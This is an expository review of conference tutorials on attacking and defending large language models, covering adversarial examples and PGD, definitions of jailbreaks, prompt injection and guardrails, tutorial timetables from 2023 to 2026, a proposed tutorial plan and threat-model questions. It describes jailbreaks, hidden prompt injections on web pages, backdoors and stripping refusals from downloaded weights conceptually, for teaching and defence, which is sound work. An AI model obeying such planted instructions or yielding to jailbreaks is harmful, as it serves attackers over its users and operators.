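# Conference tutorials on attacking and defending large language models

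## Background: what the tutorials are about and the ideas they inherited

A tutorial at a scientific conference is a taught session, usually about three hours long, in which a few researchers survey one research area for attendees. Organisers pick tutorials from written proposals. The *Call for Tutorials* for the 2026 European Conference on Information Retrieval (ECIR) specifies half-day sessions of three hours plus breaks on a single topic. Conferences in natural language processing (NLP), the study of software that handles human language, also sort proposals by kind. The joint 2027 call from EACL, the European chapter of the field's main association, and two sister conferences has a "cutting-edge" category for recent advances that earlier tutorials at the main NLP conferences have not covered. It also has an introductory category for neighbouring fields.

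Attacks on large language models became an obvious candidate for the cutting-edge category in 2023. These models, which learn from huge amounts of text to predict what comes next, had existed for some years before OpenAI released one to the general public as ChatGPT in November 2022, with training meant to keep it from answering harmful requests. Users shared ways around that training on Reddit and Discord, and during 2023 researchers automated the search for new ones. Robey, in *Robustness in the age of LLMs*, a 2024 lecture at the University of Pennsylvania, dates the start of research on attacking classifiers to 2012 and on attacking large language models to 2023. Fu, Shayegani and colleagues (2024), in *Vulnerabilities of Large Language Models to Adversarial Attacks*, a tutorial at the Association for Computational Linguistics (ACL) meeting that August, said most of the papers they would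 cover dated from 2023 and 2024.

They also addressed the objection that a search engine will turn up most of what an attacked model reveals. They answered that extracting information is not really the point. A medical assistant might reveal patient records, a coding assistant might insert flaws that someone could exploit later, and a hiring screener might pass a weak applicant whose résumé contains the right string of text.

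### The basic terms

A harmless example can illustrate all the main terms. Suppose a public library runs a chatbot that recommends detective novels, and its makers think the worst thing it could do is give away an ending.

*Safety training* teaches a language model to refuse harmful requests. The usual method is reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people compare the model's replies and further training makes the kind they prefer more likely. After safety training, the library's chatbot declines to tell a reader who the murderer is.

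A *jailbreak* is an input that makes a safety-trained model produce what it was trained to refuse. A reader who finds a wording that gets the chatbot to reveal the murderer's name has jailbroken it. Fu and colleagues explain that the jail in this metaphor is safety training. *LLM Security*, the slides of a tutorial at ACL 2025, defines jailbreaking more formally. The attacker starts with a prompt $P$ that the model refuses, and devises a modified prompt $P'$ that gets the harmful reply. When an algorithm devises $P'$, this is called *automated adversarial prompting*.

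*Prompt injection* means planting instructions in material a model reads to divert it from its user's or operator's task. For example, a publisher might hide a line on its website telling chatbots to recommend its books first. If a library's chatbot looks up the page and obeys, a reader who asked an innocent question gets a recommendation the publisher chose, even though the reply contains nothing forbidden.

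*Red-teaming* is attacking a system with its owner's consent in order to find its failures. The library might hire two people for an afternoon to try to get the chatbot to reveal endings and write down what worked. According to *LLM Security*, the term comes from military exercises and war games; in computer security, a red team simulates attacks while a blue team defends. A *guardrail* is a component around a model that checks or steers its inputs, outputs or conversation, such as a separate program that checks every reply against a list of fictional murderers and blocks any reply that names one. Unlike safety training, a guardrail doesn't change the model itself.

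Tutorials differ on where to draw the line between jailbreak and prompt injection. *From Evasion to Jailbreak* (Brau and Mura, 2026), a tutorial at an Italian security conference in February 2026, follows MITRE ATLAS, a public catalogue of attacks on AI systems, in classifying jailbreaks as prompt injections aimed at a model's safety training. Its classroom exercise is a good argument for keeping the two apart, though. Attendees manipulate a made-up airline's customer-service chatbot into giving them a free ticket. Brau and Mura point out in the slides that the chatbot generated no harmful content, so a defence that looks only for harmful content would have missed the attack.

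### The panda and the budget

Most of the theory in these tutorials started with models that label pictures. An *adversarial example* is an input that someone has deliberately altered so that a model gets it wrong. The best-known one comes from *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014). GoogLeNet, an image classifier, identified a photograph of a panda correctly with 57.7% confidence. The researchers then raised or lowered the pixel values by 0.007, about the smallest step that an ordinary 8-bit image file can record. The altered picture looked the same to a human eye, but GoogLeNet labelled it a gibbon with 99.3% confidence.

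The picture has had a long career. Fu and colleagues opened their 2024 slides with it, adding that the weakness remained unaddressed after a decade of study, and Brau and Mura used it again in 2026. (The NeurIPS 2018 tutorial on image classifiers preferred a pig that turns into an airliner.)

The 0.007 is a *perturbation budget*, the limit on how far an attacker may change an input. If $\delta$ is the change and $\epsilon$ is the limit, the most common version is $\|\delta\|_\infty \le \epsilon$, which means that no pixel value may change by more than $\epsilon$. Without a limit the problem is trivial, because an attacker could replace the panda with a photograph of a gibbon, and "gibbon" would then be the correct label.

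Why should so small a change matter? Goodfellow and colleagues argued that the cause is addition, and a classifier with three inputs is enough to see it. Let the classifier compute the score

$$s = 2x_1 - 3x_2 + x_3$$

and answer "panda" if $s$ is positive and "gibbon" if it is negative. For the input $(0.5,\ 0.2,\ 0.1)$ the score is $1.0 - 0.6 + 0.1 = 0.5$, so the answer is "panda". Now allow each input to move by at most 0.1. The attacker lowers the inputs with positive weights and raises the one with a negative weight, which gives $(0.4,\ 0.3,\ 0.0)$ and a score of $0.8 - 0.9 + 0 = -0.1$. The answer flips to "gibbon".

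In this example, as in real models, the direction of the change matters a great deal. There are eight ways to move all three inputs up or down by exactly 0.1, and only one flips the answer. That is why random noise is mostly harmless and a poor substitute for an attack. When Goodfellow and colleagues trained networks on digits with random noise added, attacks still fooled the networks 86% to 90% of the time.

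The number of inputs also matters. The largest possible shift in the score is $\epsilon$ times the sum of the weights' absolute values, here $0.1 \times (2+3+1) = 0.6$. With 3,000 inputs and the same average absolute weight, a change of only 0.0001 in each input would shift the score just as far. Photographs have many thousands of pixel values, and Goodfellow and colleagues hypothesized that deep networks behave linearly enough for small changes to those values to add up in the same way.

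### Projected gradient descent and the min-max objective

In the toy classifier the weights tell the attacker which way to push. In a deep network the attacker uses the gradient instead: the list of slopes that gives, for each pixel, how fast the model's error grows as that pixel value rises. Goodfellow and colleagues took one step of size $\epsilon$ in the direction of the gradient's signs, which is exact for a linear model and only approximate for a deep one, because the slopes change as soon as the input moves. *Projected gradient descent* (PGD) deals with this by taking many small steps and measuring the slopes afresh before each:

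$$x^{t+1} = \Pi_{x+\mathcal{S}}\left(x^t + \alpha\,\mathrm{sgn}\left(\nabla_x L(\theta, x^t, y)\right)\right)$$

Here $x$ is the original input and $x^t$ is the altered input after $t$ steps. $L$ is the loss, a number that grows as the model's answer gets worse, $\theta$ stands for the model's weights, and $y$ is the correct label. $\nabla_x L$ is the gradient, $\mathrm{sgn}$ keeps only its plus and minus signs, $\alpha$ is the step size, and $\mathcal{S}$ is the set of changes within the budget. The projection $\Pi_{x+\mathcal{S}}$ moves any point outside the budget back to the nearest point inside it.

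As a procedure:

1. Start from a random point within the budget around the original input.
2. Compute the gradient of the loss at that point.
3. Move every input value by $\alpha$ in the direction that raises the loss.
4. Pull back any value that has gone over the budget.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 until the loss stops rising, then start again from other random points and keep the worst result.

On the toy classifier, with $\alpha = 0.04$ and the original input as the starting point to keep the arithmetic short, the run looks like this:

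| Stage | $x_1$ | $x_2$ | $x_3$ | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.50 | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.50 |
| After step 1 | 0.46 | 0.24 | 0.06 | 0.26 |
| After step 2 | 0.42 | 0.28 | 0.02 | 0.02 |
| Step 3, before projection | 0.38 | 0.32 | −0.02 | −0.22 |
| Step 3, after projection | 0.40 | 0.30 | 0.00 | −0.10 |

(The name says "descent" although the loss goes up, because the method is descent on the loss with its sign reversed.)

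In *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (2017), Mądry, Makelov and colleagues made PGD the standard test. They restarted it from 100,000 random points around each of five test images, and the runs ended in many different places with very similar losses. From this they conjectured that no other attack relying on gradients alone would do much better, so a model that withstands PGD should withstand that whole class of attack. They based this on experiments with two small image datasets and did not claim a proof.

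The same paper put attack and defence into one formula. The paper states it for the whole distribution that the data come from; for $n$ training examples it becomes

$$\min_\theta \; \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \; \max_{\delta_i\in\mathcal{S}} L(\theta, x_i+\delta_i, y_i)$$

The formula is easiest to read from the inside out. For the $i$-th example, with input $x_i$ and correct label $y_i$, the attacker picks the change $\delta_i$ in the permitted set $\mathcal{S}$ that maximizes the loss $L$ on the altered input $x_i+\delta_i$. Dividing the sum by $n$ gives the average of these worst-case losses. The defender then picks the weights $\theta$ that minimize this average. Ordinary training also picks weights to minimize the average loss, but on unaltered inputs.

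*Adversarial training* puts this into practice by running PGD on each training example, replacing the original with the altered version, and updating the weights as usual. In 2017, Mądry and colleagues used it to train classifiers that kept 46% accuracy under their strongest attacks on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs, and more than 89% on handwritten digits. Mądry and Kolter noted in their NeurIPS 2018 tutorial, *Adversarial Robustness*, that robust classifiers can need more data and bigger networks, and may lose accuracy on ordinary inputs. Similarly, a language model trained hard to refuse may become less useful because it also refuses harmless requests, a problem called *over-refusal*.

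*Certified robustness* replaces the search for attacks with a proof that no change within the budget can alter the model's answer. For the toy classifier and its input, the proof is a single division, $0.5 / 6 \approx 0.083$, and no budget below that can flip the answer. In *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019) built a classifier from predictions under random noise. They certified correct answers on 49% of images from ImageNet, a large photograph collection, against any change whose overall length (the square root of the summed squares) stayed under 0.5.

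### From pixels to words

*Robustness and Adversarial Examples in Natural Language Processing*, a tutorial from before ChatGPT, links the earlier work on images to text. Chang, He, Jia and Singh (2021) taught it at EMNLP 2021, one of the large NLP conferences. The programme in the *Proceedings of the 2021 Conference on Empirical Methods in Natural Language Processing* (2021) lists it from 9:00 to 12:30. The instructors asked only for basic calculus, some machine learning and an introductory NLP course, and expected about 60% of the content to come from other people's research.

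Chang and colleagues' outline on the tutorial's website is divided into attacks and then defences, like the image tutorials. The attack half covers challenging examples written by hand, examples generated by algorithm (swapped synonyms, typing errors, paraphrases), and attacks at training time. It also covers *adversarial triggers*, strings of words that push a model towards a chosen output when added to any input. The defence half covers adversarial training, certified robustness and the detection of attacks. It also includes spurious correlations, which are patterns that hold in one dataset and fail elsewhere, although these have little to do with attackers.

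Most of the failures in that tutorial were wrong answers, such as a sentiment classifier misreading a film review or a reading-comprehension system making a mistake because someone inserted a distracting sentence. The worst case in the abstract involved no attacker. In 2017, Facebook's translation system turned an Arabic "good morning" into a Hebrew phrase meaning "attack them", and Israeli police held the man who had posted it for several hours. The outline does not mention refusal. Triggers come closest to the later work on jailbreaks, since they apply to text generation and the same string can work on many inputs.

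Some of the mathematics used to attack image models does not carry over to text, because a word cannot be changed by a tiny amount the way a pixel value can rise by 0.007. A language model turns each *token* (a word or piece of a word) into a list of numbers, but following the gradient in that space usually leads to a point that matches no token. An attacker can therefore use the gradient as a hint but must then try real tokens. Chang and colleagues note that an attacker can change several parts of a sentence independently, so the possibilities multiply. If each of ten words can be kept or replaced with one of five substitutes, there are $6^{10}$ versions, about 60 million.

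The budget is even harder to translate to text. Singh (2019), in slides for an earlier tutorial at the NAACL conference, replaces the word "like" in the sentence "I like this movie". The replacement might be "really", which is close to "like" in the model's numerical space; "eat", which is the same part of speech; "hate", which a language model scores as plausible; or "lamp", which is picked at random. A budget that counts changed words treats all four alike. But "really" and "lamp" make the sentence ungrammatical, "eat" makes it nonsense, and "hate" reverses its meaning, so a classifier that then changes its answer has made no mistake. A panda still looks like a panda after small changes to pixels, but someone has to check that a change to text preserves its meaning.

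Mądry and Kolter had recognized the general difficulty in 2018. On one slide they ask which changes an attacker may make, call the question important, and add "that we put aside". They could do this for images because a small limit per pixel was a reasonable first answer. For jailbreaks, even the weaker limits from the 2021 tutorial do not apply. The attacker has no original sentence to stay close to and may write anything the model will accept, at any length. Robey therefore defines jailbreaking as a search over prompts for one that makes the model generate objectionable content, with no set $\mathcal{S}$ in the formula. The formula also has no correct label $y$, so a person or program has to read the reply and decide whether the attack worked.

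## Choosing the scope and dividing the time

The min-max formula gave the image-classifier tutorials both a theory and an order of topics. Mądry and Kolter could teach the attacker's half and then the defender's half, and most methods they might mention belonged to one or the other. Tutorials on language models have no such formula, and since 2023 their presenters have filled the three hours in very different ways.

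### The programmes from 2023 to 2025

*Security Challenges in Natural Language Processing Models* (Xu and He, 2023), a tutorial at EMNLP in December 2023, had three sessions. One covered *backdoors*, hidden behaviours put into a model during training and set off by a trigger. Another covered *model extraction*, copying a commercial model by training a new one on its answers, and the last covered leaks of private training data. The tutorial had no session on jailbreaks.

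ChatGPT was a year old by then, so the omission looks odd today, but early proposal deadlines may explain it. Instructors write their proposals months before they teach. ACL's *Joint Call for Tutorial Proposals* (2026) set a deadline of 1 June for conferences in late October and November 2026. Research on automated jailbreaks began only in 2023, so there was little of it to base a tutorial on when proposals were due.

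Three later tutorials have timetables in minutes. *Combating Security and Privacy Issues in the Era of Large Language Models* (Chen, Xiao and colleagues, 2024), a NAACL tutorial in June 2024, kept Xu and He's three subjects and added a block on *test-time threats*, which are attacks on a finished model. Fu and colleagues taught their tutorial two months later, and ACL (2024) posted its timetable. *Guardrails and Security for LLMs* (Rebedea, Derczynski and colleagues, 2025), an ACL tutorial with ten presenters in July 2025, focused on guardrails. ACL's posted schedule for it is tentative.

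| Block | NAACL 2024 | ACL 2024 | ACL 2025 (tentative) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Background: 20 min (11%) | Introduction: 15 min (8%) | Introduction: 10 min (6%) |
| 2 | Training-time threats: 35 (18%) | Preliminaries: 35 (19%) | Content moderation and safety: 30 (17%) |
| 3 | Test-time threats: 35 (18%) | Text-only attacks: 35 (19%) | LLM security: 30 (17%) |
| 4 | Privacy: 35 (18%) | Multimodal attacks: 25 (14%) | Alignment attacks: 25 (14%) |
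| 5 | Copyright: 35 (18%) | Additional attacks: 15 (8%) | Dialogue rails: 30 (17%) |
| 6 | Future research: 30 (16%) | Causes and defences: 40 (22%) | Multilingual rails: 25 (14%) |
| 7 | – | Conclusion: 5 (3%) | In-flight steering: 25 (14%) |
| 8 | – | Questions, in two sessions: 10 (6%) | Final recommendations: 5 (3%) |
| Total | 190 | 180 | 180 |

Chen and colleagues' NAACL tutorial allots 35 minutes to test-time attacks and defences. It lists five kinds of attack, including jailbreaks, prompt injection and misleading worked examples placed in a prompt, and then four groups of defences. That leaves an average of just under four minutes for each of the nine topics.

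The ACL 2024 programme is the most attack-heavy of the three. Its three attack blocks take 75 minutes, or 42% of the session, while 40 minutes cover both defences and the causes of the models' weakness. The session runs from 10:00 to 13:00 without a break.

The ACL 2025 schedule reverses these proportions. It allots 110 minutes (61%) to content moderation, dialogue rails (which keep a conversation on permitted subjects), multilingual rails and in-flight steering (which alters a model's internal activity while it writes). The two blocks named after security and attacks take 55 minutes (31%). The split is approximate because the dialogue block also includes attacks that unfold over several turns, and the block on alignment attacks includes a defence.

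The time given to each topic may also have changed on the day. The tutorial's website has a set of slides, ACL's *Agent Safety* (2025), on models that act through tools such as web browsers, but the posted schedule has no block for these slides. If the presenters used them within the three hours, something else got less time than scheduled.

The other 2025 programmes don't list timings, but their outlines show what the organisers wanted to cover. *Jailbreaking LLMs and Agentic Systems* (Hassani, Karbasi and Robey, 2025), presented at ICML, one of the largest machine-learning conferences, concentrated on jailbreaks. The abstract on ICML's website gives three aims: to review recent attacks, defences and evaluations, with applications to robots and agents; to discuss open problems; and to walk through open-source Python code. It is the only one of these tutorials whose subtitle mentions evaluation.

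*Beyond Guardrails* (Banerjee, Hazra and Mukherjee, 2025) was a half-day tutorial at IJCNLP-AACL, the Asia-Pacific NLP conference, in Mumbai in December 2025. It grouped failures by setting (one language, several languages, text with images), then covered defences during and after training, and then evaluation. On the tutorial's website, the presenters invited anyone with an accepted paper on the subject to submit it, and promised to cover the submissions they approved. Finding recent work this way takes little effort, although it favours people who happen to see the invitation.

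*Towards Robust and Trustworthy Large Language Models* (2025), a tutorial at the Asian machine-learning conference ACML, has seven topics between its introduction and its conclusion. Only one is "Adversarial attacks and jailbreaking". The others include problems that can arise without an attacker, such as hallucination (confident false statements), social bias, and models' tendency to favour an answer because of its position in a list.

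### Where the subject went in 2026

ICML 2026 has no tutorial on attacks, although its call for proposals had made another one look likely. The call restricted proposals to six topics, one of which was "Safety, Machine Unlearning, Watermarking, and Fingerprinting" (ICML, 2026). *Announcing the ICML 2026 Tutorials* (Vernade and White, 2026) reports that the two tutorial chairs received 52 proposals, chose seven and added three invited tutorials. Of these ten, the closest to the topic is "Unlearning Data at Scale", on removing the influence of particular training data from a model. Vernade and White don't break the proposals down by topic, so the chairs may have turned down a tutorial on jailbreaks, or perhaps nobody proposed one.

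The main NLP conferences have a similar gap. None of the seven tutorials in EMNLP's *Tutorial Abstracts* (2025) or the four in EACL's *Tutorials* (2026) is about attacks. Of the six tutorial abstracts in ACL's *Proceedings of the 64th Annual Meeting of the Association for Computational Linguistics* (2026), the closest to the subject is on "knowledge control", which means changing or removing a trained model's knowledge or behavior. It mainly addresses privacy, bias and factual errors. EMNLP and IJCNLP-AACL hold their 2026 tutorials in late October and November.

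The novelty rule for "cutting-edge" proposals may be part of the reason. By the end of 2025, a general survey of attacks on language models would have struggled to meet it, since NAACL, ACL (twice) and IJCNLP-AACL had all hosted similar tutorials. The later tutorials in that series already show some adjustment. Rebedea and colleagues wrote that they wanted to go beyond single-prompt attacks, and Banerjee and colleagues mentioned multiple languages and images in their subtitle. Anyone preparing a proposal now probably needs a narrower or newer subject than "jailbreaks and defences".

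Computer-vision conferences also took up jailbreaks. At CVPR 2026, *Towards Safe Multi-Modal Learning* (Li, Li and Ye) covered threat models, attacks, jailbreaks and hallucinations in models that combine text with images, audio or video. Another CVPR tutorial covered visual jailbreaks, altered pixels, backdoors and poisoned training data, and gave attendees notebooks to run. In September, ECCV gave three hours to Gianni Franchi's "From Hallucination Detection to Adversarial Defense".

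### How much of the older programme survives

Brau and Mura's tutorial from February 2026 keeps more of the old programme than any of these. Both instructors are from the University of Cagliari, where Battista Biggio and Fabio Roli were teaching machine-learning security before the panda adversarial example was published. In a keynote at a security conference, Biggio (2025) objected to histories of the field that begin in 2014. He dated the preliminary work to 2004–2006 and listed his group's papers on corrupting training data (2012) and on evading a trained model (2013). The applications included spam filters and malware detectors.

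Lessons in the Cagliari tradition also start differently. Mądry and Kolter organised their tutorial around the formula, while Brau and Mura begin with a table from a 2018 survey by Biggio and Roli. The table sorts attacks by what the attacker wants to damage (correct answers, availability or privacy) and by whether the attacker can alter the training data or only the inputs to a finished model. Spam filters may have made this the natural starting point, because a spammer is a real opponent with a motive and a limited set of tricks.

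After the table, Brau and Mura's first thirty slides could come from a classifier tutorial of several years ago. They write the attack as an optimisation problem, solve it with PGD and show how a badly run attack makes a weak model look strong. They then cover attacks on models whose gradients the attacker cannot see, certified robustness and adversarial training. The lab's own slides from September 2025 follow much the same sequence. sAIfer Lab (2025) lists adversarial training as a defence that works but needs a lot of resources, and detectors as one that needs fewer but can be bypassed, then turns to defences that failed. The older material is also still taught without language models as the main subject. Cazzaro (2025), in *Towards Adversarially Robust ML in the Age of the AI Act*, announced a tutorial at ECAI, a European AI conference, that combined this material with European regulation.

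The second part of Brau and Mura's tutorial has sixty slides on language models. Fifteen cover automated jailbreaks and twenty cover attacks that directly change a model's internal activity, while defences get one item on the last slide of content. Certification and adversarial training take up eight of the thirty slides on classifiers. Slide counts only roughly measure time, since many of these slides repeat the previous one with a line added. Still, attendees learn how attack and defence fit together for image classifiers but learn mostly about attacks for language models.

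The ACL 2024 timetable has a milder form of the same imbalance, and lack of interest in defence probably does not fully explain it. In the classifier tutorials, adversarial training took little time to teach because a presenter who had explained PGD had already explained most of it. Defences for language models are more varied, and further training, input and output filters, prompt changes and steering of internal activity each need their own explanation. Covering defences adequately therefore takes more time than it did in 2018, and organisers who copy the old proportions will not leave enough.

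The thirty slides on classifiers are harder to justify in full. They do teach that a defence may look strong only because it was tested with a weak attack, which is also true for language models. This is easier to learn on images, where the budget is explicit and anyone can check the label. But the slides on certification explain how to build networks that limit how much a bounded change in the input can change the output, and nothing in the second part uses this. Brau and Mura point out at the end that there is no notion of an attack budget for language models. Ten minutes on the panda, PGD and the min-max objective would serve a language-model audience almost as well.

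Programmes also differ in where they place the defences. Xu and He, like Chen and colleagues, follow each kind of attack with the defences against it. Rebedea and colleagues schedule content moderation before the security block. Fu and colleagues cover all the attacks first and start the block on causes and defences at 12:10, after 130 minutes. A block that late in a three-hour tutorial tends to lose time when earlier speakers run over.

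### Leading with attacks, with defences, or with security as a whole

The main reason to lead with attacks is that it makes the material easier to teach. Attacks share one objective (find a prompt that gets the forbidden reply), so each new method can build on the last. At least some attacks have to come first anyway, because the audience can't judge whether a defence works without knowing what it was meant to stop. This order suits researchers who will go on to design or test attacks themselves. The danger is that defence becomes an afterthought. Signs of this in an outline are that defences appear only in the last third, share a heading with causes, or are listed under "future directions". Someone who runs a chatbot will learn many ways it can fail from such a session, but not much about what to change.

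Defence-led tutorials are better for people who deploy models. They can also cover failures that involve no attacker. For example, the library's chatbot might drift from detective novels into tax advice because a friendly reader asked, and an attack-led session has no natural place for that. Rebedea and colleagues include controls that keep a chatbot on topic, which they call topical rails, and describe their subject as deployment risk in production. There is also an ethical argument for leading with defence. In their NAACL proposal, Chen and colleagues acknowledged that some attacks could lead to harmful behaviour and answered that the security parts would focus on defence and detection.

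A poor defence-led tutorial becomes a catalogue of components. The history of image classifiers shows why this is a concern. sAIfer Lab's slides follow "The Rise of Adversarial Defenses" with a slide on their fall. Some of those defences had only obscured the gradients, which stopped the standard attack from running properly but left the model as vulnerable as before. A reviewer can check for this problem by asking which attack the presenters will show against each defence in the outline. If the attack wasn't designed to target that defence, the audience may overestimate how much the demonstration shows about the defence's strength.

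There is a good intellectual case for a broad security survey, despite the crowded timetable, because some of these attacks lead to others. Xu and He explain that someone who copies a commercial model by training on its answers can use the copy's gradients to craft adversarial examples, some of which will also fool the original. Chen and colleagues note that malicious training data can cause trouble long after training, when the model is running as a web product and a defender has little access to its internals. A tutorial on jailbreaks alone would miss both connections. A survey is also a reasonable choice for a large, mixed audience. Chen and colleagues expected about 300 people and assumed no specific background.

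A tutorial that surveys many topics can treat each one only briefly. Chen and colleagues' copyright block covers several methods of *watermarking*, which hides a signal in a model's output so that its owner can recognise a copy. Those methods have little in common with jailbreaks, so time spent on one doesn't help the audience understand the other. Dividing a survey's minutes by its number of topics usually shows whether it was badly chosen. With less than five minutes per topic, presenters can only define an attack and name a paper, which the audience could have got from the reading list.

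A tutorial's breadth may depend partly on the number of presenters, since members of large teams tend to bring a block each. The NAACL survey had seven instructors for six blocks, and the ACL 2025 tutorial had ten for eight blocks. The ICML 2025 tutorial had three presenters and covered only jailbreaks. Tutorials under the ICML call for 2026 may need a narrower scope, since it allows two presenters and two and a half hours.

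### A map of the field or a few methods

Presenters covering attacks and defences have to choose between showing how the whole field is organised and explaining a few methods properly. In *LLM Security*, the slides for the security block at ACL 2025, the presenters try to do both. Three slides, each marked as only a snapshot, list 22 papers on automatic jailbreaking under headings such as optimisation. The presenters then discuss a handful of approaches on separate slides. The tentative schedule allows 30 minutes for all of this plus an overview, assessment tools and red-teaming, so spending even one minute on each of the 22 papers would use up most of the block.

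A survey of the field helps attendees place the next paper they read, and its categories go out of date more slowly than the methods in them. But to learn how an attack works, attendees need to study it in detail. Once someone has followed projected gradient descent (PGD) step by step on a classifier with three inputs, for example, they can work out what happens if the perturbation budget doubles or the step size is too small, and they can read about a variant without help.

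Presenters who cover a topic in depth have to leave out nearly everything else and are tempted to keep their own work. Brau and Mura spend five slides on LatentBreak, an attack that Mura helped to develop. They spend three on GCG, an influential gradient-based attack from 2023, and one each on PAIR and TAP, well-known attacks in which one language model rewrites prompts for another. LatentBreak may deserve the attention as an example of an attack with short, readable prompts, but the slide counts would give an attendee an odd impression of its importance. The joint call for 2026 discourages this with a request that tutorials not be "self-invited talks". Chen and colleagues promised in their proposal that at least 60% of the work they covered would come from other researchers, about the same share as Chang and colleagues in 2021.

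The best compromise is probably one slide that surveys the field, followed by two methods that differ as much as possible, such as one that uses gradients to choose tokens and one that needs only the target's replies. These methods need very different access and resources, and an attendee who understands both can make a fair guess about most methods in between.

### A plan for 180 minutes

The plan below is for an audience that can train a neural network but has never studied security. The goal is for attendees to be able to read a new paper on an attack or a defence and judge how much it proves. The times exclude the coffee break, as they do under the ACL rules, where a three-hour tutorial takes three and a half hours with the break included.

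| Start | Minutes | Block | Contents |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0:00 | 10 | Opening | The basic terms on one harmless example; a list of what the session leaves out |
| 0:10 | 20 | Threat model | The panda, PGD and the min-max objective in ten minutes; then what the attacker of a chatbot wants, knows and can do |
| 0:30 | 40 | Attacks | A map (5), one white-box method in depth (20), one black-box method in depth (15) |
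| 1:10 | 15 | Measuring an attack | Who or what decides that an attack succeeded, and what a success rate leaves out |
| 1:25 | 5 | Questions | – |
| – | – | Coffee break | – |
| 1:30 | 40 | Causes and defences | Why safety training fails (10), the main places to put a defence (15), one defence in depth (15) |
| 2:10 | 20 | Measuring a defence | An adaptive attack on the defence just taught; over-refusal |
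| 2:30 | 15 | Wider systems | Prompt injection against a model that reads web pages and uses tools |
| 2:45 | 5 | Closing | Open problems and the reading list |
| 2:50 | 10 | Questions | – |

Attacks and defences each get 40 minutes, or 22% of the session. Defences get the same amount of time in the ACL 2024 timetable, but here they start after 90 minutes instead of 130, just after the coffee break. If the first half runs over, it cuts into the break, and the audience will object without the organisers having to step in.

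The 35 minutes on measurement are the biggest departure from the three published timetables. None of them has a block for it, although the ACL 2025 schedule includes assessment tools and evaluation in other blocks. Classifier tutorials could cover measurement briefly because the budget and the correct label already determined most of how to measure an attack. With language models, two papers can report the same success rate after using different judges on different requests, and an attendee who doesn't know this will misread both. The part on measuring attacks comes before the break because claims about defences depend on it. The part on measuring defences comes straight after the defences themselves, so that the audience sees the example defence it has just learned attacked by someone who knows how it works.

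Compared with the ACL 2024 tutorial, the plan takes 35 minutes from attacks and 20 from the introduction and preliminaries. It gives 35 of those 55 minutes to measurement, 15 to wider systems and 5 to extra questions. The shorter attacks section loses coverage, since Fu and colleagues had 25 minutes for attacks that use images and this plan only places them on the map.

The tutorial does not cover backdoors, privacy or copyright. The presenters should say so in the first ten minutes, while people who came for those subjects can still change rooms. One of the agent slides from ACL 2025 shows how to do this. It lists the kinds of risk that agents bring and marks some of them as out of scope for the day.

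Fifteen minutes on wider systems is too little for anyone who builds agents, but this is still the first block to cut when time runs short. It has to stay long enough to show that a model can refuse every harmful request and still follow instructions that a stranger has put on a web page. For an audience of mainly agent developers, it would be better to swap this block with the black-box attack and add the question time at the end to it.

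To fit a slot of two and a half hours, like ICML's in 2026, presenters can cut the block on wider systems and one of the two attacks taught in depth. The black-box attack is the one to drop if the audience knows the classifier literature, because the white-box method follows directly from PGD. For practitioners, it is better to keep the black-box attack and drop the white-box one, since most people who attack a commercial chatbot cannot see its weights. Dropping the white-box attack saves five minutes more than the shorter slot requires, which can go to questions. With two presenters, the coffee break is the natural point to change over. Whoever teaches the attack in the first half should then return at 2:10 to break the other presenter's defence.

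## Stating the threat model

The plan above leaves ten minutes for the threat model, the statement of what the attacker wants, knows and can do, which is enough if the presenter has written it out beforehand. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019) explains why a defence needs a threat model. A scientific claim has to be falsifiable, meaning that some possible experiment could contradict it. If a company claims only that its chatbot is "robust", it can dismiss every successful attack as one that doesn't count, so nothing can refute the claim. A critic could also break into the server, alter the model and declare the claim refuted, without learning anything about the defence.

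### Six questions in order

Carlini and colleagues divide a threat model into the attacker's goals, knowledge and capabilities. For a language model it helps to split capabilities into three and to add a question about harm:

1. **Goal.** What does the attacker want to happen?
2. **Knowledge.** What does the attacker know about the model and its defences?
3. **Access.** What can the attacker read, send or change?
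4. **Stage.** Does the attack take place during training or after release?
5. **Limits.** How many attempts, how much money and what kinds of input does the attacker have?
6. **Harm.** Which replies or actions count as a success for the attacker?

The first five resemble the headings that NIST (2025), the US standards institute, uses in its taxonomy of attacks on machine learning. The sixth hardly came up in the image-classifier tutorials because the correct label determined the answer.

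For the second question, the usual default is Kerckhoffs' principle, a rule from nineteenth-century cryptography that the defender should assume the attacker knows how the defence works. Carlini and colleagues allow small secrets if the defender can easily replace them and an attacker cannot work them out by querying the system. A new random number generated for each reply meets both conditions, but a secret list of banned words fails the second because an attacker can try words and see which ones the system blocks.

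### What the attacker can reach

The terms for access come from the older literature. Fu and colleagues list three levels on one slide. With *white-box* access, the attacker knows exactly how the victim model works, including its weights and gradients. With *black-box* access, the attacker sees only inputs and outputs. *Grey-box* access is anything in between, which they describe only as partial. For example, an attacker might see the probabilities the model gives to possible next words, or know which public model a company started from.

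"Grey-box" covers so many kinds of access that a presenter should always say what the attacker has. *Operationalizing a Threat Model for Red-Teaming Large Language Models (LLMs)* (Verma, Krishna et al., 2024) sorts attacks on a finer scale, by where they enter the system. The scale runs from the text box of a finished application, which anyone can use, through the programming interface and the documents a model looks up, to the model's internal activity and training data.

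The meaning of "white-box" has also changed. It used to mean that the attacker could read a classifier's weights but not alter them, because anyone who can retrain a classifier can simply make it perform badly. In *Position*, a paper arguing that research on attacking language models is making no progress, Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2025) point out that this restriction no longer applies. Someone who wants a forbidden answer doesn't mind damaging the model's other abilities. If the weights can be downloaded, the attacker can train the refusals away or delete parts of the network. A white-box threat model should therefore specify whether the attacker may change the weights or only read them.

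Carlini and colleagues note that robustness to a white-box attacker implies robustness to a black-box one, but not the reverse. This also holds for language models, but it is harder to apply. On images, gradient methods reliably found the worst cases, so a failed attack was evidence of robustness. Rando and colleagues write that people still find stronger attacks on language models than automated methods do, so a model that withstands an automated white-box search may still be vulnerable to attacks written by hand.

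### What happened to the perturbation budget

Tutorials on attacking image models limited the attacker with a perturbation budget, which caps how much the input can be changed. Tutorials on jailbreaks have mostly dropped this limit.

Let an attacker add 20 tokens of any kind to a prompt, and let the model's vocabulary contain 32,000 tokens. The number of possible additions is

$$32{,}000^{20} \approx 10^{90}$$

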